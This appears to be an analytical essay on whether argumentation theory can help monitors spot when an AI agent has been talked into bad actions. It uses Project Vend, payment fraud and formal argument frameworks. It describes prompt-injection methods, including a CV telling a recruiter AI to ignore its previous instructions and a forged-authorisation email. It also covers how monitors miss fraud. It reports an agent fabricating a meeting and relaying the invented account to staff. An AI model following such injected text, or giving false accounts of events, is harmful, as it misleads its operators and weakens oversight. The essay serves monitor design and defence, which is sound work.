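# Can argumentation theory tell a monitor when an AI agent has been talked into something?

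## What a monitor sees, and what it is to be talked into something

Argumentation theory is the study of how people make, challenge and defend claims by giving reasons. It has roots in logic, rhetoric and law. Its formal branch is mostly the work of philosophers and computer scientists, who define relations between arguments and use them to compute which arguments a reasonable party should accept.

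That branch bears on a practical problem with AI agents. A customer, a web page or another agent can talk an agent into acting badly. An agent can reason in writing before it acts, and a second program can read that reasoning. If manipulation left recognisable signs in the reasoning, the second program could look for them. Theories of argument suggest several candidates: a conclusion that does not survive the objections to it, claims that support one another in a circle, a breach of the rules of fair dialogue, and an intention that the persuader keeps hidden. On a rival view, the evidence lies outside the text.

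### Agents, traces and monitors

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. At each step, a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, chooses an action, such as searching the web, sending a message or placing an order. The agent takes the action, and the model reads the result and chooses the next one. Most current models write text for their own use before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes it as thinking out loud. According to the brief, the trace often correlates with the computation inside the model but is not guaranteed to mirror it.

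A *monitor* is a program or model that reads an agent's trace, and often its actions, and flags what looks wrong. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the operator can then block the flagged action, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. They also quote a sentence that a monitor could catch without a theory of argument: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A trace in which the transfer looks well supported is harder to catch.

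*Monitorability* is the usual measure of how well a monitor can do. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of it as the monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The property may be an outcome (did the agent cheat on a coding task?), a process (which steps did it take?) or an influence (why did it give this answer?). Whether somebody talked an agent into a payment is a question about influence, and it is hard to answer because the payment itself may look like many legitimate ones. Monitorability differs from *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reports the factors that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also draws this distinction.

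### The records a monitor may have

A monitor can read at most four kinds of record: the trace, the messages and documents that reached the agent, the actions the agent took, and its memory, meaning the notes it keeps for later use. What the monitor can find out depends on which of these it reads. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this, using X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the final action or answer, and Y for the property of interest. A prompt-only monitor maps X to a probability distribution over the values of Y, an output monitor does the same with the pair (X, O), and a chain-of-thought monitor uses Z. The usefulness of the trace is then the difference in accuracy between the best possible chain-of-thought monitor and the best possible prompt-only monitor.

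*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on small models that run the same layers several times. Monitors that read only the actions did much worse than monitors that read the trace or all the messages. On a legal-judgment task, the action-only score for the smaller model fell from 93 to 32 per cent as the number of loops rose from four to eight. These models are unusual, and the size of the gap may not carry over to the large models behind commercial agents.

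Security guidance also supports keeping broad records. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. Failed calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several tries. The log should also include the agent's memory. The full history of a long job does not fit into the text a model can process at once, so the agent relies on its notes, and a false claim that enters them one week can become a premise the next, with no record of who first made it.

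Not everyone who runs an agent gets its trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, developers who build on its Claude models receive either a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, or an empty field. The empty field is the default on the newest models, and no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries on request. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do provide the raw trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on for one such family. A firm that builds a purchasing agent on a leading hosted model will therefore be monitoring summaries at best. Anthropic holds that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a minor idea may matter more for detecting persuasion, such as the half-sentence in which the agent noticed that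 nobody had telephoned.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report of June 2025, describes an AI agent whose customers talked it into a series of bad decisions. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, put a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

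The employees used Slack to coax discount codes out of Claudius. It then lowered the prices it had already quoted to many others based on those codes, and it gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

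The agent yielded both to the employee who had a good reason and to the customers who had little reason beyond wanting a lower price. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests.

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described that December, used newer models and added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Claudius was still gullible. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then announced that the colleague who had proposed the name was now the real head of the business. According to an account that To Vima republished, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got nearly all the stock for free, including a PlayStation 5 that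 someone had talked the agent into buying for "marketing purposes".

Another episode from the second phase ended well. The two agents were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for delivery in January. A member of staff pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts, and the chief-executive agent cancelled the plan. To an onlooker, this reversal resembles the bad ones, because in each case the agent changes course after receiving a message. But unlike the message about the vote, the one about onions contained something that anyone could check.

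### Good reasons, manipulation, injection and self-persuasion

A *persuader* is whoever or whatever supplies a message meant to change an agent's belief or action. It may convince the agent with good reasons or manipulate it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of the difference, though it covers the opposite case, in which AI systems influence people. It defines both rational persuasion and manipulation as forms of persuasion, which aim to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is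 only one kind of manipulation, since someone can also manipulate a person by playing on their guilt without saying anything false.

These definitions classify influence by how it works, whatever its outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The result is harmful, but the persuasion was still rational. A monitor therefore cannot infer manipulation from a bad result or rule it out because of a good one. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". In one of their examples, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation.

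Not all of this applies to agents. It is unclear what an agent's autonomy would be, and an agent's weak points, such as an eagerness to please, need not match human ones. The part about means applies more easily. For a monitor, the relevant sense of *manipulation* is intentional influence on a belief or action that depends on concealment, pressure or deception rather than on reasons open to inspection. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. There are also formal definitions based on the persuader's intent.

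An agent may also do what a stranger wants without weighing any reasons. In what security specialists call prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside material, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. The hidden text contains no argument for hiring the applicant, so argumentation theory has nothing to assess.

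Real attacks can combine injection with manipulation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, which wins trust under false pretences. One email, which outside researchers reported to the company, opened with pleasantries about a meeting the previous Thursday, listed some routine tasks and stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details for checking. It worked half the time in testing. The claim of authorisation is a false premise, so this attack is a manipulation as well as an injection. OpenAI notes that catching such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

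Finally, an agent can reach a bad conclusion without a persuader. At the end of March 2025, Claudius began to claim that it was human and promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated the explanation to puzzled employees and went back to normal. The agent had invented a premise that supported a conclusion it could use. A monitor should flag the invented meeting, which matches nothing in the message log, but it would be wrong to report that someone had manipulated the agent.

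A crude monitor could ignore all these differences and flag every change of mind. If an agent revised a hundred decisions in a week after reading messages, one of them because it was manipulated, the monitor would catch that one but raise ninety-nine false alarms, including one for the cancelled onion contract. Making the agent more stubborn until the alarms stopped wouldn't help, because agents should yield to good reasons, as in the onion case.

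### A supplier's new bank account

Payment fraud is a small example for trying out any proposed test. Hardy (2026), in *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, describes its usual form among people. A company approves a transfer to a real supplier, for a real invoice and the right amount. Only the bank account has changed, because of an email from the managing director's own address, and nobody phones to check. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, the wider class of such frauds, at $3 billion.

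Software agents have begun to make purchases. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs now runs businesses in which a lead agent delegates procurement to sub-agents. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, warns that fraudsters need only fool the AI that people ask for help, and asks who should bear the loss when the fraud succeeds.

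Imagine, then, a purchasing agent that pays a company's invoices. A message arrives from a regular supplier. It asks for payment to a new account and adds that the company's finance department has already confirmed the change. Four arguments bear on what to do:

- **A:** Pay into the new account, since the supplier asks for it.
- **B, against A:** A change of account needs confirmation by telephone, and nobody has made the call.
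- **C, against B:** Finance has already confirmed the change.
- **D, against C:** Only the supplier's own message says that finance has confirmed it.

Each argument after A *attacks*, or counts against, the one before it. An agent that stops at C will pay. An agent that reaches D no longer has an answer to B, so it should delay the payment. D is an unusual argument because it concerns where a claim came from rather than whether the claim is true. A monitor that sees only the trace may be unable to tell whether D holds, but one that also sees the incoming messages and the finance department's records can check.

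If finance had actually confirmed the new account, and the agent had read the confirmation in the company's own system before paying, the trace might still run through A, B and C in exactly the same words. But D would be false, the agent would have been right to pay, and an alarm would be a mistake.

A usable test for manipulation has to handle both versions of the story, so it must meet three requirements. It must rely only on what the monitor has, which is some combination of trace or summary, messages, actions and memory, and never the supplier's private intentions. It must flag the case where the supplier's message is fraudulent and has deceived the agent, however fluent the agent's reasons for paying. It must also avoid flagging the case where finance has confirmed the account and the agent was rightly convinced.

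Meeting two of the three is easy. Using only the available records, a monitor that flags every change of mind would catch the fraud, and one that flags nothing would never disturb an honest payment. A human investigator who could ring the finance department and question the supplier would be able to tell the fraud from the honest request, but only with evidence that the monitor does not have.

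## The view that acceptability of arguments is the test

The purchasing agent might write all four arguments into its trace, including D, the objection that the only evidence for the change is the supplier's own message. If it then pays without having written an answer to D, it has acted against its own reasoning, whatever the supplier intended.

The case for using acceptability as the test is that a monitor can compute it. An argument is acceptable, roughly, if it survives the objections to it. An agent that acts on an argument defeated by others it holds has gone wrong by its own standards, and a monitor can prove this with a solver, a program that computes which arguments survive. The proof doesn't require guessing the persuader's motives, recognising a trick seen before or judging whether the payment is wise. Claudius came close to this kind of failure when it conceded an employee's objection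 to its discounts and was offering them again within days. A monitor that had recorded the conceded objection could have reported that the new discounts conflicted with it.

### Attack and defence

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) tried to formalise the old saying "the one who has the last word laughs best". In the paper's example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the second's government refuses to recognise their own. The second makes the same complaint in return, which leaves them level. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins, whether or not the accusation is true.

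Dung's *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It leaves out everything else, including the content of the arguments. On this account a rational agent accepts only what it can defend against every attack, and a few definitions make that exact:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
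- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

We can find the grounded extension of a finite graph by starting with the empty set, working out which arguments it defends, and repeating this with each resulting set until the set stops changing. For the payment example, the rounds are as follows.

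| Round | Graph with A, B and C | Graph with A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty |
| 1 | {C} | {D} |
| 2 | {A, C} | {B, D} |
| 3 | {A, C} | {B, D} |

The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers. In the smaller graph, the only such argument is C. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so the second round adds A. The third round adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the agent pays. In the larger graph, only D has no attackers. D defends B by attacking C, so the second round adds B. Neither B nor D attacks B, so A stays out. The grounded extension is now {B, D}, which means that adding D has reversed the status of A, B and C, and the agent does not pay.

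On a simple chain like this, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. They can differ when two arguments attack each other. In a standard example, Nixon was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker and therefore a pacifist. Each argument attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, one containing each argument, and the grounded extension is empty. A graph whose only argument attacks itself has no stable extension.

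For a monitor guarding payments, the grounded extension is the natural choice. If one clerk writes that finance confirmed the account and another denies it, a monitor that needed only one preferred extension to support the payment would allow it. Whether finance confirmed the account is a question of fact, and Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, a survey of formal models, gives a reason for more caution about such questions. An arbitrary choice between two equally good actions can be rational, but picking at random between two experts who disagree about a fact seems irrational.

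The same survey describes the grounded calculation as a game. A proponent puts forward an argument, then the opponent and proponent take turns attacking each other's last move. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and whoever runs out of moves loses. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its proponent can always win. With D in the graph, the moves are A, B, C, D, so the proponent, with no reply to D, loses. The game format makes a verdict easy to explain to an auditor, because an alarm could print those four moves.

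### What an argument is made of

Dung's arguments have no internal structure, so somebody has to decide beforehand which arguments attack which. ASPIC+, a framework that Prakken helped to develop, builds arguments from parts and derives the attacks. An argument starts from premises, which are either axioms that cannot be attacked or ordinary premises that can. It then reaches conclusions by applying strict rules, which allow no exceptions, or *defeasible* rules, whose conclusions hold unless there is a good reason against them.

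Written out this way, argument C has the premise that the supplier's message reports a confirmation by finance. The conclusion, that finance has confirmed the change, follows by the defeasible rule that what a regular supplier reports is presumably so. An opponent can attack the argument in three places. They can *undermine* it by attacking the premise, for example by arguing that the agent misread the message, which mentions no confirmation. They can *rebut* it by attacking the conclusion, for example by pointing to a refusal in finance's own log. They can *undercut* it by attacking the step from premise to conclusion. D is an attack of this third kind, because it is an objection only to treating the supplier's word as enough to show that finance confirmed the change, which finance may still have done.

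The difference matters in practice because ASPIC+ also uses a ranking of arguments. Undermining and rebutting succeed only if the argument under attack is not stronger than the attacker, whereas undercutting succeeds whatever the ranking. An agent persuaded to trust the supplier above its own records would reject a rebuttal from those records, and its ranking would justify doing so, but it could not dismiss D in the same way. ASPIC+ takes the ranking as given, so a monitor that uses the agent's ranking also inherits any changes the persuader has made to it.

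Defeasible rules often follow familiar patterns, which argumentation theorists have collected along with the questions a careful hearer would ask about each. For an appeal to an expert, Prakken lists six questions, including whether the expert is personally reliable and whether the claim rests on evidence. In ASPIC+, such questions point to possible counterarguments. A monitor could therefore keep a similar list for claims that rest on somebody's word and use it to find objections like D.

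### Degrees of strength

A grounded extension gives a yes or a no for each argument. Other methods compute an *argument strength*, a number from 0 to 1, and count supporting arguments as well as attacks. The best known is probably the DF-QuAD rule. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, by Rago, Toni and colleagues, introduced it as an aid to decisions.

Each argument has a starting score *s*. The strengths of its attackers combine into one number, *x*, by the formula 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ), so two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75. The strengths of its supporters combine in the same way into *y*. A side without arguments counts as 0. If *x* is at least as large as *y*, the argument's final strength is *s* − *s*(*x* − *y*). If *y* is larger, the final strength is *s* + (1 − *s*)(*y* − *x*). An argument with one attacker of strength *v*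 and no supporters therefore has a final strength of *s* − *sv*.

Suppose every argument in the payment example starts with a score of 0.5. Without D, C stays at 0.5, B falls to 0.25, and A falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. With D, C falls to 0.25, B rises to 0.375, and A falls to 0.3125. Adding D, the objection that reversed the grounded verdict, therefore lowers A's score by 0.0625.

A drop of that size makes it hard to choose a threshold. The agent would pay in neither case with a threshold of 0.5, even when nobody has raised an objection to C. A threshold of 0.35 separates the two cases, but only someone who had already done this calculation would choose it. As the chain grows longer, the strength of A approaches one third, alternating above and below it, and each new argument changes the strength by half as much as the one before.

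The drop is small because the starting scores are low. On a chain of four arguments, it equals the product of the four starting scores. If each score were 0.9, the strength of A would fall from 0.819 to about 0.163, and a threshold of 0.5 would work well. A starting score of 0.5 expresses indifference, and four arguments with that score cannot settle much. Halving the starting score of C, with no D in the graph, also lowers A to exactly 0.3125, so a monitor cannot tell from the number alone whether the agent found an objection or merely had a vague doubt.

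Supporting arguments make things worse. Add one supporter for A with a score of 0.5, say that the invoice matches a real order.

| Starting scores | A without D | A with D |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| All 0.9 | 0.819 | 0.163 |
| All 0.5, with one supporter for A | 0.625 | 0.5625 |

Now A exceeds 0.5 in both cases. In a typical payment fraud, this supporter would be true but irrelevant to whose account receives the money. Under the DF-QuAD rule, a persuader can therefore outweigh a decisive objection by adding true but irrelevant claims. Dung's framework has only attacks, so A would still be rejected no matter how many such claims the persuader added.

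### Language models that build the graph

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that uses these strengths to decide whether a claim is true. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim and, in the deeper version, for and against each of those arguments. The model then gives each argument a starting score. Finally, ordinary code applies the DF-QuAD rule and labels the claim true if its strength exceeds 0.5, a threshold the team considered suitable and did not tune.

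They tested the system on true-or-false claims that they derived from three sets of questions, about common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine, using 500 claims from each. For comparison they asked the same models directly, and also had them reason step by step first. The shallow version, with one argument on each side, had these accuracies in per cent:

| Model and claims | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model scores the claim |
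|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

So the graph reduces accuracy only slightly, and anyone can repeat the calculation that leads from the arguments to the verdict. A reasoning trace may be unfaithful, so the verdict may not follow from it in the same way. A user can also contest the verdict by changing the arguments' scores. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false, and lowering the score of one fallacious counterargument from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the label to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument for a claim, or lowering the score of one against it, cannot weaken the claim.

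The last two columns show that accuracy falls by seven to nine points when the claim starts at 0.5 and the verdict rests entirely on the arguments. Much of the system's success evidently comes from the model's opinion of the claim before any arguments are taken into account. This is less encouraging for a monitor, because in a case of manipulation the persuader may have changed that opinion.

The results also depend heavily on how the model scores the arguments. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) kept the same design but compared asking the model for its confidence with three more elaborate methods, which sample several answers and measure how far they agree. Asking was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 combinations of model, data and settings. With GPT-4o mini on the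 misconceptions, a neutral claim and one argument on each side, accuracy was 75 per cent when the model stated its confidence and 51 per cent, about chance, under the weakest alternative. The study used fairly small models and ran each experiment once. Even so, a difference of 0.0625 in the strength of A looks fragile when the choice of scoring method can change accuracy by 24 points.

### Why a solver should do the calculation

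A monitor could skip the graph and ask a language model which arguments prevail. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works. They took 325 arguments, linked by 303 attacks and supports, from an online debate encyclopedia and the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. They computed each argument's strength with QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD, giving every argument an initial score of 0.5. Then they gave four models the text without the attack and support links and asked them to rank the arguments by strength.

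The models' rankings agreed only moderately with the computed ones. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, average agreement on the encyclopedia debates was 0.11 with a plain instruction and 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. On the play, the averages were 0.11 and 0.35. Models did better on the short third act, with 11 arguments, than on the first, with 39. With the plain instruction, agreement was much higher for the shortest arguments than for most longer ones. When the team shuffled the encyclopedia debates but kept every attack and support intact, agreement for one model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 0.45 to 0.34 even with the best prompt. Because a persuader can choose when to speak, a ranking that depends on speaking order is a poor defence against persuasion.

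Some of this disagreement may not be error. The computed ranking starts by treating every argument as equally credible, so a model has good reason to depart from it when an argument is implausible. The four models also date from 2024.

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, removed the first of these doubts and tested newer models. Their benchmark sets out the rules, premises and preferences of ASPIC+ explicitly, so a program can check the answers. It contains 1,440 problems of twelve kinds. In some, the model works out which claims stand or finds what defeats a given claim. In others, it changes the set of arguments so that a chosen claim wins or loses. The 18 models tested included neither Anthropic's models nor OpenAI's proprietary ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4 per cent of the problems completely, with 88.1 per cent in the simplest third and 76.5 per cent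 in the most complex. It was fully right on only 57.5 per cent of the problems that required finding what defeats a claim, although its average partial score on them was 93.6 out of 100.

Judging most of the arguments in a chain correctly is of little use here, because one misjudged argument near the end reverses every verdict above it, as D does in the payment example. An agent can also make such a mistake and act on a defeated argument without anyone having persuaded it, so the acceptability test would raise some alarms when the agent was only confused.

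Deveci and colleagues then trained a small model on problems from the same generators, and the share of new problems it solved completely rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. It improved much more on tasks that call for changing the arguments to get a desired result, where success rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent, than on tasks that call for analysing them, where it rose from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent. A persuader has to make a chosen claim win, while a monitor has to analyse the arguments, so a monitor that relied on a model's own judgment might fall behind.

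It has no need to, because code can compute the answer exactly once a graph exists. Each round of the grounded calculation either adds an argument or ends the process, so a graph of fifty arguments allows at most fifty rounds of additions. Deveci and colleagues used one such program to mark the models' answers and checked it against another that different people had written. The two programs agreed on the status of every claim in 11,400 evaluations. Preferred and stable extensions can take far more computation on large graphs, but developers regularly enter solvers in competitions on these problems too. *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) announced the final results of the sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation, and ICCMA's *Results and Data* lists a solver called Fudge in first place at deciding whether some stable extension contains a given argument. The hard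 part is the earlier step of turning a trace into a graph without errors.

### Winning by omission

Suppose the fraudulent message arrives and the agent thinks of A, B and C but never of D. Even if the monitor extracts all three arguments correctly, the solver returns {A, C}, the agent's reasoning counts as good by this test, and the payment goes through with no problem recorded.

The main objection to the view concerns the definition of acceptability. An argument is acceptable only relative to a graph, and the grounded extension includes any argument that nothing in the graph attacks. It is cautious only about conflicts between arguments, so a lie that nobody challenges is accepted in the first round, before any argument that needs defending. Dung compares default reasoning to arguing with Nature, where a conclusion stands as long as no counterargument turns up. The comparison doesn't fit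 fraud, because a fraudster, unlike Nature, hides counterarguments on purpose.

Prakken shows how little a speaker needs to conceal for a listener to accept an unjustified conclusion. Paul wants to convince Olga of a conclusion and has a chain of reasons for it. He gives only the last step, because Olga could attack any premise he states. When she asks why he believes that step, Paul, being honest, reveals the premise underneath. Olga happens to know something that counts against it, and Paul withdraws his claim. Together they had known enough from the start to see that the conclusion was unjustified, but a more trusting Olga, who concedes whatever she cannot argue against, would have accepted it without asking.

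A persuader can also do the opposite and supply more arguments. If the agent does think of D, a second message may explain that finance confirmed by telephone and has not yet updated its system. This explanation attacks D. If nothing attacks the explanation, C becomes acceptable again, and so does A. The old saying about the last word then describes a vulnerability, because the persuader can always send another message.

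Of the three requirements for a usable test, acceptability does well on the one about records, because a monitor can apply it using only the trace, without knowing what the supplier was thinking. It also doesn't flag the honest payment. But it catches the fraud only if the agent has already written down the objection that exposes it, and a competent deception gives the agent no reason to write it down.

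### Who supplies the missing argument

Defenders of the view can reply that it was always meant to test an argument against more than the objections the agent happened to consider. Prakken treats the search for counterarguments as part of the test, so an argument deserves more confidence if it survives a more thorough search. The monitor should therefore add counterarguments and independently known facts to the graph before it runs the solver. Adding D does produce the right verdict, but this reply doesn't explain where the monitor would get D.

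The agent itself is the easiest source to use. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that an agent write a structured record before it commits to a plan or stores a memory, listing the claim, the evidence, whatever would defeat the claim and what evidence is missing. The paper offers a design and illustrations but no experimental results. In one illustration, a rescue team's flood plan looks sure to succeed until the record shows how thin the support for that prediction is, and the system requests a drone observation before going ahead. A form with an empty box for missing evidence might well prompt a purchasing agent to think of D. But Chang and Chang doubt that a model working alone can test its own claims, since it "contains no second side". The agent also fills in the form after reading the supplier's message, so the message could influence what it writes.

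Other models could provide a second side. *MArgE* (2025) extends argumentative language models by drawing on several models to judge a claim. A model that had never seen the supplier's message would be free of its influence, but it also wouldn't know what the message says about finance, and any model that can assess C has to read the message. Several models might all find the same message convincing. One of them may well ask who says that finance confirmed the change, but none of them can find the answer by thinking about it.

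With a standing list of critical questions, the monitor would raise D whenever an argument rests on the word of someone who stands to gain. The list alone would block honest payments as readily as fraudulent ones, so the monitor must also be able to look up the answers. If it can read finance's records, then in the honest case it finds that finance confirmed the change and adds this as argument E, against D. The rounds now bring in E, then C, then A, and the agent pays. In the fraudulent case there is no such record, so D stands and the agent waits.

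Both verdicts are correct, which no version of the test achieved from the trace alone. But this is mostly due to the lookup. A rule forbidding payment to a changed account without a confirmation on file would have reached the same verdicts without a graph. The graph becomes useful when several objections interact, or when nobody foresaw the case and wrote a rule for it.

In unforeseen cases, a person may have to supply the missing argument. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model generate arguments, each with a pointer to its source text, and that a solver decide which are acceptable. In the paper's example, the system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. A physician then adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the solver recalculates, which may reverse the recommendation. The pointers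 would be useful to a monitor because the one attached to C would lead back to the supplier's message. Providing someone in the physician's role is harder. Claudius and its chief executive were lucky that a colleague had heard of the Onion Futures Act, which is unlikely to be on any list of standard questions. Companies usually put an agent in charge of invoices so that staff don't have to read them, which leaves no one to notice such a problem.

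## The view that circular support gives manipulation away

The acceptability test misses a fraud when nobody writes down the objection that would expose it. A search for circular support doesn't need that objection. If two claims support each other, a program can find the loop in an argument graph without checking whether either claim is true.

People have also long associated circular reasoning with trickery. Logicians call it *begging the question*, which means arguing for a conclusion from premises that the hearer could accept only by already accepting the conclusion. Walton (1991), who worked through more than 100 cases, treats it as a tactic for avoiding the burden of proof and blocking the hearer's legitimate questions. If persuaders use this tactic, circular reasoning in an agent's trace might be a sign that one has succeeded.

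### A note that vouches for its own source

On Monday the purchasing agent reads the supplier's message and writes in its memory that finance has confirmed the new account. On Thursday the invoice falls due, and the agent wonders whether the message was genuine. It looks in its notes, finds that finance confirmed the change, decides that the message must have been genuine, and pays. The reasoning involves three claims:

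- **M:** The supplier's message is genuine.
- **F:** Finance has confirmed the new account.
- **P:** The agent should pay into the new account.

M supports F, because the message is the agent's only evidence of a confirmation. F supports M, because finance probably wouldn't have confirmed a fraudster's account. F also supports P.

The standard way to find such a circle is depth-first search. The program starts at any claim, follows an arrow of support to the next claim, and keeps a list of the claims on its current path. When a claim has no untried arrows, the program backs up to the previous claim and tries another arrow from there. If an arrow leads to a claim already on the path, the program has found a circle. Starting from M, the program goes to F and then to P, which has no further arrows. It backs up to F and follows F's other arrow, which leads back to M, a claim already on the path.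 The program needs to cross each arrow only once, so even a very large graph takes little time.

But the search can only follow arrows in the graph. Thursday's trace runs in a straight line from the note to the message to the payment. It lacks the arrow from M to F, which dates from Monday, when the agent wrote its note without saying where the claim came from. To restore that arrow, a monitor needs the claim's *provenance*, a record of its source.

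The monitor must also recognise a claim when the wording changes. The same claim might appear as "account change approved internally" in the note and as a statement that finance signed off in Thursday's trace. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, illustrates the difficulty with a nineteenth-century textbook argument: unbounded freedom of speech must be advantageous to the state, because it is highly conducive to the interests of the community that everyone should enjoy unlimited liberty to express their sentiments. The premise restates the conclusion in different words, but a diagram made with Araucaria, a program for drawing arguments, shows two claims and one arrow, with no circle.

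Recognizing that two claims are the same sometimes takes knowledge of the world. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, gives the example of inferring that Mark Twain lived in Hartford from the premise that Sam Clemens did, which is circular because they were the same man. A program without that knowledge can miss the circle. If it matches claims too loosely, it can also find a circle that isn't in the agent's reasoning, for example by treating "finance confirmed the invoice" and "finance confirmed the account" as one claim.

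### Why a valid argument can prove nothing

A circular argument such as "A, therefore A" is deductively valid, since its conclusion cannot be false if its premise is true. Suber (1994), in *Question-Begging Under A Non-Foundational Model of Argument*, argues that such an argument still should not persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion, because that person should also doubt the premise. It may persuade them anyway, for instance if the circle is very large or well disguised.

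Philosophers have explained the fault in circular arguments in two ways, which Walton traces to Aristotle. On the epistemic account, we should prove what is less well known from what is better known, and a circular argument breaks that order. On the dialectical account, one party in a dialogue is trying to remove the other's doubt, and a circular argument can't do this if the doubter could accept a premise only by relying on the conclusion. Walton thinks the two accounts can coexist, and attributes the fault to the argument's failure to serve its purpose of removing doubt.

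One of his examples is close to the payment case. Smith wants credit from a bank and offers his friend Jones as a reference. The manager asks how the bank can know that Jones is trustworthy, and Smith vouches for Jones. The fault in Smith's argument is that the support for a premise depends on the conclusion, whereas the argument about free speech repeats a claim in other words. Walton and John Woods had named these two forms dependency and equivalence in 1975. The agent's circle is a case of dependency, since the supplier's message supports a confirmation that is then used to support the message.

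For chains of references, Walton suggests forbidding anyone to appeal to the same source twice. A monitor with good provenance records could enforce this rule, but it would not stop a persuader who backs each source with a new one, so that *a* vouches for *b*, *c* for *a*, and so on. Such a chain isn't circular, but it never reaches a source the hearer has reason to trust.

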